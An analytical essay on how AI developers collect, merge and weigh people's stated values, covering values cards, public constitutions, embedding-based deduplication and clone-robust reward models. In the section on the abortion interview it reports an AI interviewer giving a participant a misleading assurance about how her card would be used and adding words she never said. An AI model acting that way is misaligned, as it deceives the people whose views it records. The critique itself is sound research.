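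These results show that the lists are plausible, not that anyone uses the listed values to make choices. It's easier to approve a sensible entry than to think of a missing one. ValuePrism's 97,700 value entries also contain only about 4,200 distinct values. The same word comes up for many situations, so the explanation has to convey what it means in each.

Models can learn from this format. Sorensen and colleagues trained models of five sizes on ValuePrism, and human raters preferred the lists from the three largest to those from GPT-4 itself. But a list with honesty on one side and a friend's well-being on the other still doesn't determine what a chatbot should advise.

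### What goes on a values card

The values card builds on Taylor's idea of a value. People rarely describe their values as criteria for choosing, so Klingefjord and colleagues ask them what they pay attention to.

Klingefjord and colleagues draw on theories that treat a choice as a series of small decisions. At each step, a person keeps or drops an option because of some criterion, so the things they pay attention to while choosing reveal their criteria. The researchers call each criterion an attentional policy.

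A parent dealing with the homework problem might look at the clock and at whether her son seems interested. She looks at the clock as a means to an end, so that he finishes before bedtime. But she might watch for his interest even if doing so didn't improve his marks, because she thinks noticing it is part of being a good parent. That attentional policy would be constitutive, meaning that she regards paying attention to his interest as part of living well.

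On this definition, a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that a person often uses together in the same kind of choice. The card lists these policies under a title and a one-line summary.

The chatbot asks about similar choices, slogans, past episodes and admired people to draw out these policies. Its instructions also tell it to check that the policies are constitutive before a separate prompt drafts the card.

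Klingefjord and colleagues split "honesty" into three cards to show what the format adds. Suppose a friend asks whether his wedding speech was any good.

- **Epistemic Humility** directs attention to doubts about one's own claim and to the line between fact and speculation. Someone choosing by it might answer that the speech seemed long but that the other guests were laughing.
- **Honest Exchange** directs attention to precise wording and to chances for the other person to share their view. This person might ask what the friend was aiming for and then name the story that dragged.
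- **Embodied Authenticity** directs attention to whether the words match an inner sense of truth, even when speaking feels risky. This person might just say that the speech was dull.

A dataset that recorded only the word "honesty" would show these three people in full agreement.

Some cards are still vague. "Inspiring Discipline", from the homework prompt, lists "strategies for instilling discipline", which adds little to the word "discipline". "Igniting Curiosity" lists moments when the user's eyes light up, which a text chatbot can't see. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a person and for a language model may sometimes differ.

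### Is a card clearer than a principle?

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for structured formats with the example of a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A model given the principle "be helpful to users" could hand over the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without solving the problems. The principle doesn't specify which of these is helpful, so the model falls back on patterns from its training and may answer differently next time.

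They propose "thick models of value", formats that specify what values are and how they relate to each other. They compare this to a type system in programming, which rejects entries of the wrong kind. A thick model can limit what a value may be about, tie it to real practices, check what purpose it serves, or require it to improve on an earlier value. The card takes the first approach by leaving out criteria that are only means to an end.

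The three creators of the values card were among the core contributors to *Full-Stack Alignment*, so the paper isn't independent support for the format. *Full-Stack Alignment* also calls thick models "still mostly theoretical".

The argument does explain why cards could help. A card about learning might list signs that the student can now solve the problem alone, which gives a model a clearer reason not to hand over the answers than "be helpful" does. But a card is also text, and a language model still has to decide what counts as such a sign. Edelman and colleagues object that nobody can prove that a model following text principles will never recommend self-harm, but the same is true of a model following cards.

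Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two versions of a conversation about a child who doesn't want to take Ritalin. GPT-4 used cards from the study in one version, and Claude 2.1 used principles from Anthropic's constitution in the other. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the format because the models differ, and one researcher played the user in the GPT-4 version. A better test would be to give several people the same card and the same two replies, count how often they pick the same reply, and repeat this with a principle.

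One result from the study could mean that the cards are too general. Participants saw cards from their own prompt mixed with cards from the other two, and picked the ones they thought wise to apply to their own prompt. They chose 38.2% of the cards from their own prompt and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that cards carry over to new situations, but cards too vague to distinguish a question about abortion from one about rioters' weapons would produce the same result. The software also favoured cards similar to the participant's own, which would narrow any gap between the two rates.

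### What participants' approval can show

In the study, 97% of participants got as far as a values card, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. Participants whose first message was more ideological were just as likely to feel that their values expressed what they cared about. For comparison, the researchers ran two Polis exercises with 300 people each, and those participants gave lower ratings on all the relevant questions. People evidently didn't feel that the interviewer had pushed them toward values that weren't their own.

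The ratings are weaker evidence that the cards are accurate. Most people would be happy to hear that they value curiosity or humility, including people who rarely act on either. The 97% is the share of participants who reached a card, whether or not it was right. Some of those cards came from other people's interviews, because the software showed participants an existing card when it classified that card as matching their own.

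Researchers could show each participant their own card next to a stranger's card from the same prompt, without saying which is which. If people couldn't pick out their own, the high approval would be weak evidence that the cards capture what each person values.

*AI and My Values* (2026) used a similar blind test, asking participants to choose between a profile of their values from a standard questionnaire and one that a language model had inferred from their chats. They chose the questionnaire's profile 75% of the time. The model was at a disadvantage on values that had never come up in the chats, and an interview about a single prompt has the same problem.

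### From a slogan to a card

Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete interview, with a participant who picked the abortion prompt. A language model had rated her opening message the most ideological of all responses to that prompt, so this is an extreme case.

She first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred and that abortion is murder. The chatbot asked for a time when she had made a decision based on these values. She replied with a commandment, and it asked again. She then wrote that in college she had once thought she was pregnant, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. The chatbot told her that she had been "torn between your personal situation and your faith", although she hadn't described any conflict between them.

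She said her faith had matured and she had changed her mind. She now thought about how others would feel, and she recalled being scared and not fully considering the outcome. The chatbot summed this up by telling her that she reflects on the full outcomes of her actions. That may be true now, but she had only mentioned failing to do it in the past. After she brought up the Bible, the chatbot asked whether consulting it made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both.

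Under the resulting card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. One of the card's four items is feelings of "loyalty and blessing", words she had not used. The card doesn't mention the sanctity of life, the feelings of others or the Bible.

She accepted the card "as long as the person is a Christian", because encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", but she still refused. It then asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she wrote, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the card shown in the transcript doesn't include her condition.

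The chatbot's assurance was misleading. Klingefjord and colleagues collect cards to build a shared moral graph, and a model trained on it would apply the winning cards to anyone in a similar situation. The participant had objected to this use and agreed only after the chatbot told her it wouldn't happen.

Klingefjord and colleagues consider the interview a success because it turned a divisive slogan into something less ideological. The interviewee's main claim, though, was that abortion is wrong for everyone, and a card that describes what she pays attention to cannot record that claim. Leaving it out may make the cards easier to reconcile, but it also removes the view she came to express.

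Her condition would have been easier to keep. A card could have a field for whom it applies to, much as NormBank lets annotators specify a person's religion. Researchers could also print the participant's words next to each item on the card, which would have shown that loyalty and blessing never came up in the interview.

Omissions like these can also occur in interviews on other subjects. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that AI interviewers may misunderstand answers or leave relevant details out of their summaries. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes research in which language models' errors in categorizing interview material varied with the interviewee's gender, education and refugee status. If errors in card-writing also vary between groups, adding participants won't average them out.

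### How rewording changes a principle

The meaning of some Polis statements also changed when Huang and colleagues put them into the "Choose the response that…" form, although they tried to change as little as possible.

| Original statement | Final principle favours | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Never sexually harass" | The response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" | A ban on an act became a comparison of how users would see it |
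| "AI should never control humans" | The response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" | A ban became a matter of degree |
| "AI should not show others how to harm themselves" | The response that most discourages self-harm, plus an order not to choose ones that show how | The ban stayed |

If both replies are harassing, a ban would reject both, but a comparison still favours one. Training on many such comparisons should push the model towards less harassing replies, but the participant's instruction was stronger than that. The first row also makes users' reactions the standard, so harassment that a user doesn't recognise might pass. The researchers chose to keep a ban in the third row, so the template could express one.

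Huang and colleagues list this rewording as one reason the constitution may not represent the public's views well. Participants voted on the statements before the researchers turned them into principles, so the votes don't show whether people endorse the final wording. The researchers could have checked this with a second vote on the 75 principles.

The one-line comparison is only one way to write such a document. LawAI, a legal research group, notes in a commentary that there is still no default way to write an AI constitution. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is philosophical and discusses the model's psychology, and it reads quite differently from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

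### Does an AI interviewer change what people say?

Even if a card matched the transcript perfectly, the conversation itself could have shifted the participant's answers. An experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) suggests that this can happen without any attempt to persuade. They asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. Each participant wrote advice on three different dilemmas.

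In the second round, 150 participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions never to recommend a decision, and these instructions named no values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

After each round, participants rated how much they resembled people in short descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted the score for socially focused values, such as tradition and care for others, from the score for personally focused ones, such as independence and achievement. From the first round to the second, people who had chatted moved 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) towards personal values relative to the readers. After the third round, which involved no AI, this gap was close to zero.

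A values interview produces its card during the conversation, when a temporary shift like this would be strongest. The effect might be smaller in an interview, because an interviewer mostly asks questions, while the models in the experiment suggested considerations. Researchers could check for a shift by asking people to confirm their cards a day later. A satisfaction survey probably wouldn't reveal it, since participants' opinions of the AI didn't predict how far their values moved.

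The chatbot also drafts the card, which makes it a kind of writing aid. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate, and their attitudes afterwards leaned towards that side. Most didn't notice the influence, and warnings didn't reduce it. In Rahman and colleagues' own experiment, people's advice repeated words and ideas from their own chats.

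In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues raise this concern about free-form text, pointing out that after a long dialogue with an AI system, it becomes hard to separate what users would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted. The same objection applies to values cards, as the item about loyalty and blessing shows.

*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) cites a study by Rhim and colleagues in which people revealed more about themselves to survey chatbots that were more conversational. They also gave slightly more answers that made them look good, which is a drawback in an interview about values.

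A survey's answer options can also put ideas into people's heads, as Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Conversational Interviewing*. As part of their study with 571 respondents, an AI system interviewed people in Germany about migration and was instructed to stay neutral and avoid steering their answers. The transcripts contained reasoning that a long standard questionnaire missed, including very different ways of thinking about migration among groups with similar attitude scores. Respondents who finished the interview rated it at least as highly as the questionnaire, though completion rates differed between the voice and text versions.

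The quality of an interview also depends on how well the prompt suits the model. When Wuttke and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 in a pre-test, the interviewer lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions, so they went back to GPT-4o. A team that replaces the model halfway through collecting values cards could therefore see the cards change even if people's values haven't.

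## When do two statements express the same value?

Any large collection of written values contains repetition. The Polis participants submitted 1,127 statements, many of which were requests for honesty, fairness or safety in slightly different words. Before developers can measure support for a value or draw up a list of principles, someone has to decide which statements express the same value.

A false merge combines entries from people who want different things. Suppose one parent writes that a chatbot should respect her son's independence, meaning that he should choose when to do his homework. Another writes that it should encourage self-reliance, meaning that a child should solve homework problems without help. A merged entry called "independence" would count both parents as supporters, though either might reject the advice the other wants. The person whose wording is dropped loses the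 most, especially if few others share that view.

Failing to merge statements of the same value leaves duplicates in the collection. If ten parents praise curiosity in ten different ways, curiosity takes up ten entries, while a concern that only one parent raised takes up one. Duplicates can also hurt the parents who praised curiosity, because if people have to choose between entries, supporters of curiosity will split their votes ten ways.

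With a stricter test for sameness, developers merge fewer distinct values by mistake but leave more duplicates in the list. Duplicates are easier to repair because anyone who reads the list can spot them, while a mistaken merge can't be detected unless the developer keeps the original entries.

### Merging by hand

In Collective Constitutional AI, the 30-vote rule and the moderators' cuts had already reduced repetition, leaving 275 statements. Huang and colleagues took the most widely supported of these until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They matched the number because they had not adapted their training algorithms and wanted a similar document. To count the ideas, two people independently split the statements into ideas and settled their differences by consensus.

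Three people then independently grouped similar statements and again settled their differences by consensus. Huang and colleagues published the merges, so readers can check them. In one, they kept "The AI must be fair and impartial" and dropped "The AI should be fair", noting that the first "subsumes" the second.

The person who wrote the longer statement would have no complaint about the merged one, but the person who wrote the shorter one might, because fairness doesn't always mean impartiality. One of the organisers' own seed statements said the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and someone who agreed with it could want a fair AI without wanting an impartial one. The merged statement includes everything that person wanted, plus something they may oppose.

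Another merge changed who the rule was about. The team combined "The ai should not hurt humans" with a statement that the AI should not encourage users to harm themselves or others. The result covers only encouragement and no longer bans the AI itself from hurting people. Little was lost here, because a separate merged statement says that the AI shouldn't harm anyone.

The published table lists two statements about asking clarifying questions as the sources for the entry on accepting all kinds of people. This is apparently a copying error, and it means readers can't check that merge from the table.

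Careful reading didn't remove all the repetition either. Five of the 75 final principles still ask for honesty or truthfulness by name.

### Three statements about honesty

Three of the public's statements were that the AI should "be honest", "tell the truth" and "not lie". The team merged the first two with a statement about reliability and kept the third separate.

One way to test that decision is to look for a reply that satisfies one statement and breaks another. Suppose the parent asks whether her strict rules have put her son off homework, and everything she has described suggests they have. The replies and verdicts below are illustrations.

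| The chatbot's reply | "Not lie" | "Tell the truth" | "Be honest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the rules have probably contributed | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Gives homework tips and ignores the question | Satisfied | Broken | Debatable |
| Says, correctly, that many strict parents have no such trouble, to suggest that she isn't responsible | Satisfied | Debatable | Broken |
| Says that the rules had nothing to do with it | Broken | Broken | Broken |

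The three statements agree on the first and last replies, which are the easy cases, but disagree when the chatbot stays silent or misleads the parent with a true sentence. By this test, keeping "not lie" separate was right, but merging the other two was doubtful.

The people who wrote the statements may not have had these distinctions in mind. Someone who typed "Ai should not lie" might be just as annoyed by the evasive reply and might accept "be honest" instead. The wording isn't enough to tell, but a researcher could show both writers the same four replies and merge their statements only if they judged the replies the same way.

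### What embeddings measure

Asking every pair of authors is impractical. A thousand statements make about 500,000 pairs, so larger projects rely on text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and learns to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

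The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. If each text had only two numbers, (3, 1) and (2, 1) would have a similarity of 0.99, while (3, 1) and (−1, 3) would have 0. Software can then merge every pair above a chosen threshold.

The trouble is that one number has to cover every way in which two statements can differ. These invented pairs show the problem.

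| Difference | First statement | Second statement | Same value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The AI should correct users' mistakes | The AI should not correct users' mistakes | No |
| Scope | The AI should not lie | The AI should not help users lie | No |
| Level of detail | The AI should not lie | The AI should not lie about being an AI | No |
| Wording only | The AI should be easy to understand | Chatbots ought to write so that anyone can follow | Yes |

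The opposites in the first pair share a topic and nearly all their words, while the paraphrases in the last pair share hardly any words, so an embedding model may well score the opposites as more alike. Any similarity threshold loose enough to merge the paraphrases would then also merge the opposites.

Better embedding models can reduce errors with negation, but differences in level of detail are harder to handle. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which of two statements is broader. For example, everyone who opposes all lying by an AI also opposes its lying about being an AI, but someone can oppose that specific lie without opposing all the others.

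### Clustering principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses embeddings to recover principles from comparison data. For each pair of replies, a language model proposes principles that could explain the person's choice. Many of these principles are near-repeats, so the k-means algorithm groups their embeddings into a preset number of clusters. The software keeps one principle at random from each cluster, then tests how well these principles predict the original choices.

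Findeis and colleagues found it important not to use too few clusters, because a good principle could be lost before anyone tested it. Using more clusters leaves duplicates, but they can filter those out later. Merging two different principles at this stage is permanent, so they were right to accept more duplicates.

A random choice can also keep a principle that doesn't represent its cluster. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) criticises the original method for this and instead keeps the principle closest to the cluster's centre. That should make the chosen principle more typical of its cluster, but an unusual view that lands in the wrong cluster will almost never be kept.

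In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed number of clusters with a threshold when working with comparison data. They set it at 0.42, which they found appropriate in their experiments, and used 0.3 in a final round meant to merge only near-identical principles. They call these similarity thresholds, but the lower number is stricter, so they must be distances. If distance means one minus cosine similarity, the cut-offs correspond to similarities of 0.58 and 0.70. Bell and colleagues say the choice of embedding model isn't critical, but the cut-offs probably wouldn't carry over to another model, because the spread of scores differs between models.

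The method also uses a language model to summarise only the five principles nearest the centre of each cluster, because summaries of entire large clusters sometimes turned into long lists of details. The summary can cover more views than a single principle, but it may be a sentence that nobody in the cluster would have written.

### Matching values cards

Klingefjord and colleagues used embeddings only to find cards that might be merged. After each interview, the software drafted a values card and searched a shared pool for cards with similar embeddings. It embedded each card's attentional policies but not its title or instructions, so two cards would not match just because both were called "Honesty."

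A language model then compared the new card with its neighbours. It could treat two cards as the same only if they met all four of these criteria:

- A person following one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as a person following the other.
- Someone who had expressed one card would feel that the other fully captured what they cared about.
- Both cards had roughly the same level of detail.
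- The people behind the cards would see any remaining difference as an oversight and agree to correct both.

These criteria deal directly with scope and detail, which a similarity score can't do. For example, they would separate the Epistemic Humility and Honest Exchange cards from the previous section, even though both mention the limits of one's own knowledge.

If the model found a match, the participant saw the existing card in place of the new one and said how well it represented what they cared about. If it found none, the new card joined the pool. The pool ended with 85 values, and 95% of participants felt their merged card represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues think that adjustments, such as using people's approvals to tune the embeddings, could raise this to 99%.

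Checking a merge with the person it affects is an advantage over the other methods, but the 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants judged the existing card without first seeing the one drafted from their own interview, so they couldn't tell what the merge had removed. The figure also doesn't account for missed merges, because people whose cards weren't matched to an existing one had nothing to check.

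The number of values is a reason for doubt too. About 485 of the 500 participants reached a card, an average of nearly six per value. It would be surprising if six people independently paid attention to exactly the same things. Either the language model applied the first criterion loosely, or the interviewer had already steered people towards similar cards.

The result can also depend on which card arrives first. Suppose card B is close enough to match both A and C, but A and C don't match each other. If B arrives first, the other two merge into it and the pool has one value, but if A and C arrive first, it has two. Comparing each new card with a fixed one prevents a long chain of small differences from joining cards that have little in common, but it also means the first person to express a value sets its wording for everyone after them.

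### Taxonomies and fixed lists

Another approach is to sort entries into categories. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, did this with values that appeared in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They started with 700,000 conversations and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgments. Claude then labelled each value in these conversations with one to four words, which produced 3,307 distinct values expressed by the AI and 2,483 stated by users.

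To organise the AI's values, the researchers embedded the labels and grouped nearby ones using k-means. A language model proposed broader categories for each group, removed overlapping proposals, assigned every label to its best category and renamed the categories to fit their contents. Repeating this gave 266 categories, then 26, then 5, and the researchers edited unclear names by hand. They had asked for five top categories in advance, so the five broad kinds of value (practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal) partly reflect that choice.

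In a hierarchy of values, two statements can count as the same value at one level and as different values at another. "Patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy" can stay separate at the lowest level, where a doctor or teacher would want to distinguish them, and developers can use a higher level when they need fewer entries. Somebody still has to choose the level, and that choice affects the results.

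Counting two labels as one value can change how the users' values rank. "Clarity" appeared in 2.2% of the conversations and "clear communication" in 1.4%, and both are among the ten most common values. If they are the same value and never appeared in the same conversation, their combined share is 3.6%, which would move clarity from third place to second, just behind authenticity at 3.8%.

A fixed list avoids new labels. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) had GPT-4o label arguments written by other models, using the 301 values from a dataset of everyday dilemmas. Results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same categories. But the list itself can contain duplicates. One short argument for confronting a friend who helps himself to food and belongings received four labels, including "Respect for Personal Space" and "Respect for Boundaries", which may be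 the same value. A fixed list also leaves out any value its makers didn't think of.

### How often do people agree on the value in a text?

All these methods assume there is a fact about which value a statement expresses. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues tested how much people agree on this. They used ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle with compatible values side by side. Twelve annotators received definitions and examples, and two of them independently chose the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts.

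The two annotators chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58. Agreement on ordinary texts would probably be lower, because the researchers had selected unusually clear ones. They chose only from the third of 43,165 texts on which two language models had agreed. But annotators could pick only one value per text, so some disagreements may be about which of two values was the main one in a text that expressed both.

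People look far more consistent when they only have to approve an answer. For 95% of the texts, at least one of the two annotators chose the language models' label, but both chose it for only 61%. In *Values in the Wild*, reviewers of 80 conversations agreed with the extracted labels in 98.8% of cases for the AI's values and 93.8% for users' values. Huang, Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another. Like the reviewers' agreement with the labels, the 95% approval for merged values cards shows that people accept a suggested match, but not that they would have made it themselves.

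Language models make similar mistakes, and they confuse some pairs of values mainly in one direction. Chetvergov and colleagues tested 20 models, which picked the reference value first 68% of the time and included it in their top three 89% of the time. The models labelled 29.5% of the texts about universalism (concern for all people and nature) as benevolence (concern for people close to oneself), but labelled 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. If developers used such labels to merge entries, a demand for equal treatment of strangers would often be merged with a wish to be kind to friends. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, chose the reference value 86% of the time and made most of these errors less often.

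### Should a merged entry keep its count?

A developer can merge repeated statements and still record how many people made them. For example, it could keep one entry on honesty and note that 60 people had asked for it. The public constitution has no such record. It gives a principle favouring the response with the "least jealousy towards humans" the same standing as one favouring truthfulness, and most voters agreed with both. Writing a statement takes more effort than voting, so the number of people who raise a concern unprompted could show how much it matters to them. Huang and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight, though they say some are likely to matter more to people than others.

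They ignored repeats because people may have submitted similar ideas without having seen all the earlier ones. The average participant cast about 38 votes, enough to cover only one in seven of the 275 statements left after moderation. People who had already seen a statement about honesty had little reason to write another, so the count for honesty depends partly on the order in which the software showed the statements. A few people who write many entries could also inflate the count.

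The share of viewers who agree is a better measure of support because it accounts for how many people saw the statement. It still doesn't show how strongly they care.

Counts are more informative when people speak before seeing anyone else's answer, as they did in the interviews. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These produced 20 distinct values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of the conversations (22%). The count depends on the merging rule, though, since a looser rule would have produced fewer values with more people counted under each.

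Bell and colleagues let the number of people who hold a view affect whether it appears, but not how much weight it gets. They grouped people's statements of the principles they want AI to follow using proportionally fair clustering, which is designed to give every sufficiently large group of similar statements a representative. They set the number of clusters so that each would represent at least three statements, so a view held by only one or two people could be absorbed into a neighbouring cluster. They advise against this method for comparison data, because the prompts an annotator happens to receive may not cover their most serious concerns.

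Bell and colleagues ranked clusters of statements by how tightly the statements were packed, as a rough stand-in for consensus. Three people who used almost the same words could therefore outrank 50 who described one value in different ways. They warn that their scores are not valid expressions of support, and that developers should check with the people affected before using the resulting principles.

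## What do leftover duplicates do to a trained model?

Some near-duplicates will remain in the training data after any attempt to merge them. Adding a copy of one answer can change which answer scores highest, even if no annotator changes their mind. Voting theorists have studied this problem for decades.

### Clones in elections

Suppose 60% of voters want a left-wing mayor and 40% want a right-wing one. If two almost identical left-wing candidates stand and each voter names one favourite, the left-wing vote may split 30–30, so that the right-wing candidate wins.

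In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed a requirement that rules this out, called independence of clones. Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting method meets the requirement if removing all but one of the clones doesn't change the winner, except that the remaining clone wins if a removed one would have. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) explains that few methods meet it. One is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes.

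Perfect clones are rare in large elections. Delemazure found none in 1,070 Scottish local elections, although parties often ran several candidates. They are far more common when a few people rank AI-written texts. In 2,581 exercises, five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written from their opinions. A pair of perfect clones appeared in 36.5% of these exercises, compared with 17.3% when Delemazure generated the rankings at random.

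In feedback data, the candidates are chatbot replies. Models usually write a new reply each time, so two long replies rarely match word for word, but they may differ only by a synonym or the order of two sentences. These near-copies are harder to handle than exact copies, which engineers can easily find and whose comparisons they can pool.

### How a reward model ranks answers

In the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. This is the same as counting how many head-to-head contests the candidate wins across all the voters. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, use a version of this count called the average win rate:

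$$\text{AWR}(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y}p(x\succ y)$$

Here m is the number of answers, and p(x ≻ y) is the share of comparisons in which x beats y. Each answer counts as tied with itself, so p(x ≻ x) = 0.5.

Standard training fits Bradley-Terry scores to people's choices by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make those choices most probable. Regularised maximum likelihood also adds a penalty for large scores. Building on earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, Procaccia and colleagues proved that the fitted scores satisfy this equation for every answer:

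$$\text{AWR}(x)=\lambda\, r(x)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

The left side is the answer's average win rate in the data. On the right side, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum is the average win rate that the scores predict. The right side increases with r(x), so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The reward model therefore ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count.

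*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) states this match for direct preference optimisation on the condition that every annotator ranks all the answers and the original model gives each answer the same probability. In practice, some answers are more likely than others before training starts, and some pairs get more comparisons.

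The Borda count fails Tideman's requirement. In the exercises with AI-written statements, it failed for 9% of the pairs of perfect clones, while instant-runoff voting never did. For pairs that all but one of the five people ranked together, the failure rate was 29% for the Borda count and 15% for instant-runoff voting.

### A copy that changes the winner

Suppose annotators compare three replies to the homework question. The replies recommend the screen-time rule (R), asking the boy what he finds hard (A), and a family homework hour (F). The win rates below are invented.

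| Reply | Against R | Against A | Against F | Average | Average after copying R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.543 | 0.5325 |
| A | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.533 | 0.5375 |
| F | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.423 | 0.3975 |

R leads at first because it beats F so often. Adding an exact copy of R gives every reply one more opponent. R can only tie with its copy, but A beats the copy 55% of the time, so A takes the lead. If R and its copy each count for half, R's average returns to 0.543 and A's to 0.533, and R leads again.

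A slightly worse copy can have the opposite effect. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red and green are clones because all five people rank green just below red. Red wins the Borda count with 7 points, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Green helps red because everyone prefers red to green, while only three people prefer blue to green.

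These reversals can happen only when no single set of scores fits all the comparison results. In the homework example, R beats F 68% of the time and A beats F 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, R should then beat A about 63% of the time, but it wins only 45%. Such mismatches can easily arise when a dataset pools people with different priorities, so leftover duplicates are more likely to matter on contested moral questions than on questions where people broadly agree.

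### Robustness to approximate clones

Procaccia and colleagues adapted Tideman's idea to reward models. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of answers M and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. If developers add an answer x′ within distance ε of some answer x in M, then

$$|r'(x)-r'(x')|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r(y)-r'(y)|\le\delta \ \text{ for every } y \text{ in } M$$

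Here r and r′ are the scores before and after the copy is added. A close enough copy must get nearly the same score as the original and leave every other score nearly unchanged. The definition applies only when the data match the population's true win rates, because in a small dataset the extra comparisons may contain real information.

Regularised maximum likelihood fails this test. The proof uses a population of three groups that rank three answers differently, much like the homework example. Adding an exact copy of the third answer moves the top rank from the first answer to the second. The copy is at distance zero from the original, so no distance is small enough to prevent the change.

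Delemazure's results suggest that near-copies are difficult for any method. He proved that every voting method that follows the majority when there are two candidates fails a near-clone version of Tideman's requirement, however close the clones are. But two candidates can count as near-clones in his proof even if a few voters place them far apart. Procaccia and colleagues instead assume every annotator values close answers almost equally. They also allow small changes in the scores, which could still reverse a very close race.

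Their assumption is risky for moral advice, because replies with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings.

### Weighting answers by their region

To make training robust, Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to answers that have close neighbours. They treat every possible answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight, w, is the share of this space that is nearer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. The method then finds the scores that minimise

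$$-\sum_{x,y}w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x\succ y)\log\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

Adding the weights to the usual calculation makes the fitted scores rank answers by a weighted average win rate, in which beating two near-copies counts about as much as beating one answer. Procaccia and colleagues proved that this method is robust to near-copies.

The paper illustrates the weights with a square with sides of length 1. The square has answers at three of its corners, and the paper then adds a near-copy of the answer at (1, 1).

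| Position of the answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | none | 0.395 |

The near-copy and the original together have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the original has without the near-copy. But the near-copy has almost all of that combined weight, because it lies between the original and most of the square. If annotators see the two answers as equals, this uneven split does little harm.

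Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that near-identical items shouldn't get such different weights, and that the result depends on where one draws the edges of the space. In their method, every item gets a ball of the same size, and items whose balls overlap share the overlap equally. With a single radius of 0.4 in the example above, the original and its near-copy would each get a weight of about 0.18, and the other two answers would get about 0.32 each. Their full method averages over many radii. Developers still have to choose the radii and a measure of distance, so the weights depend partly on their judgment of which answers count as similar.

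### The "Describe Paris" test

Procaccia and colleagues also tried their method on text. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then simulated the annotators, acting 40% of the time as someone who liked romance best, 30% as someone who liked food best and 30% as someone who liked art best, with different second choices for each.

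The researchers made two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. In the second, the descriptions could also focus on restaurants, a topic that nearly duplicates food. They trained small neural networks on the embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results of 20 runs.

With standard training, the topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art when restaurants were added. With the weighted method, the rewards stayed roughly the same and romance still had the highest average.

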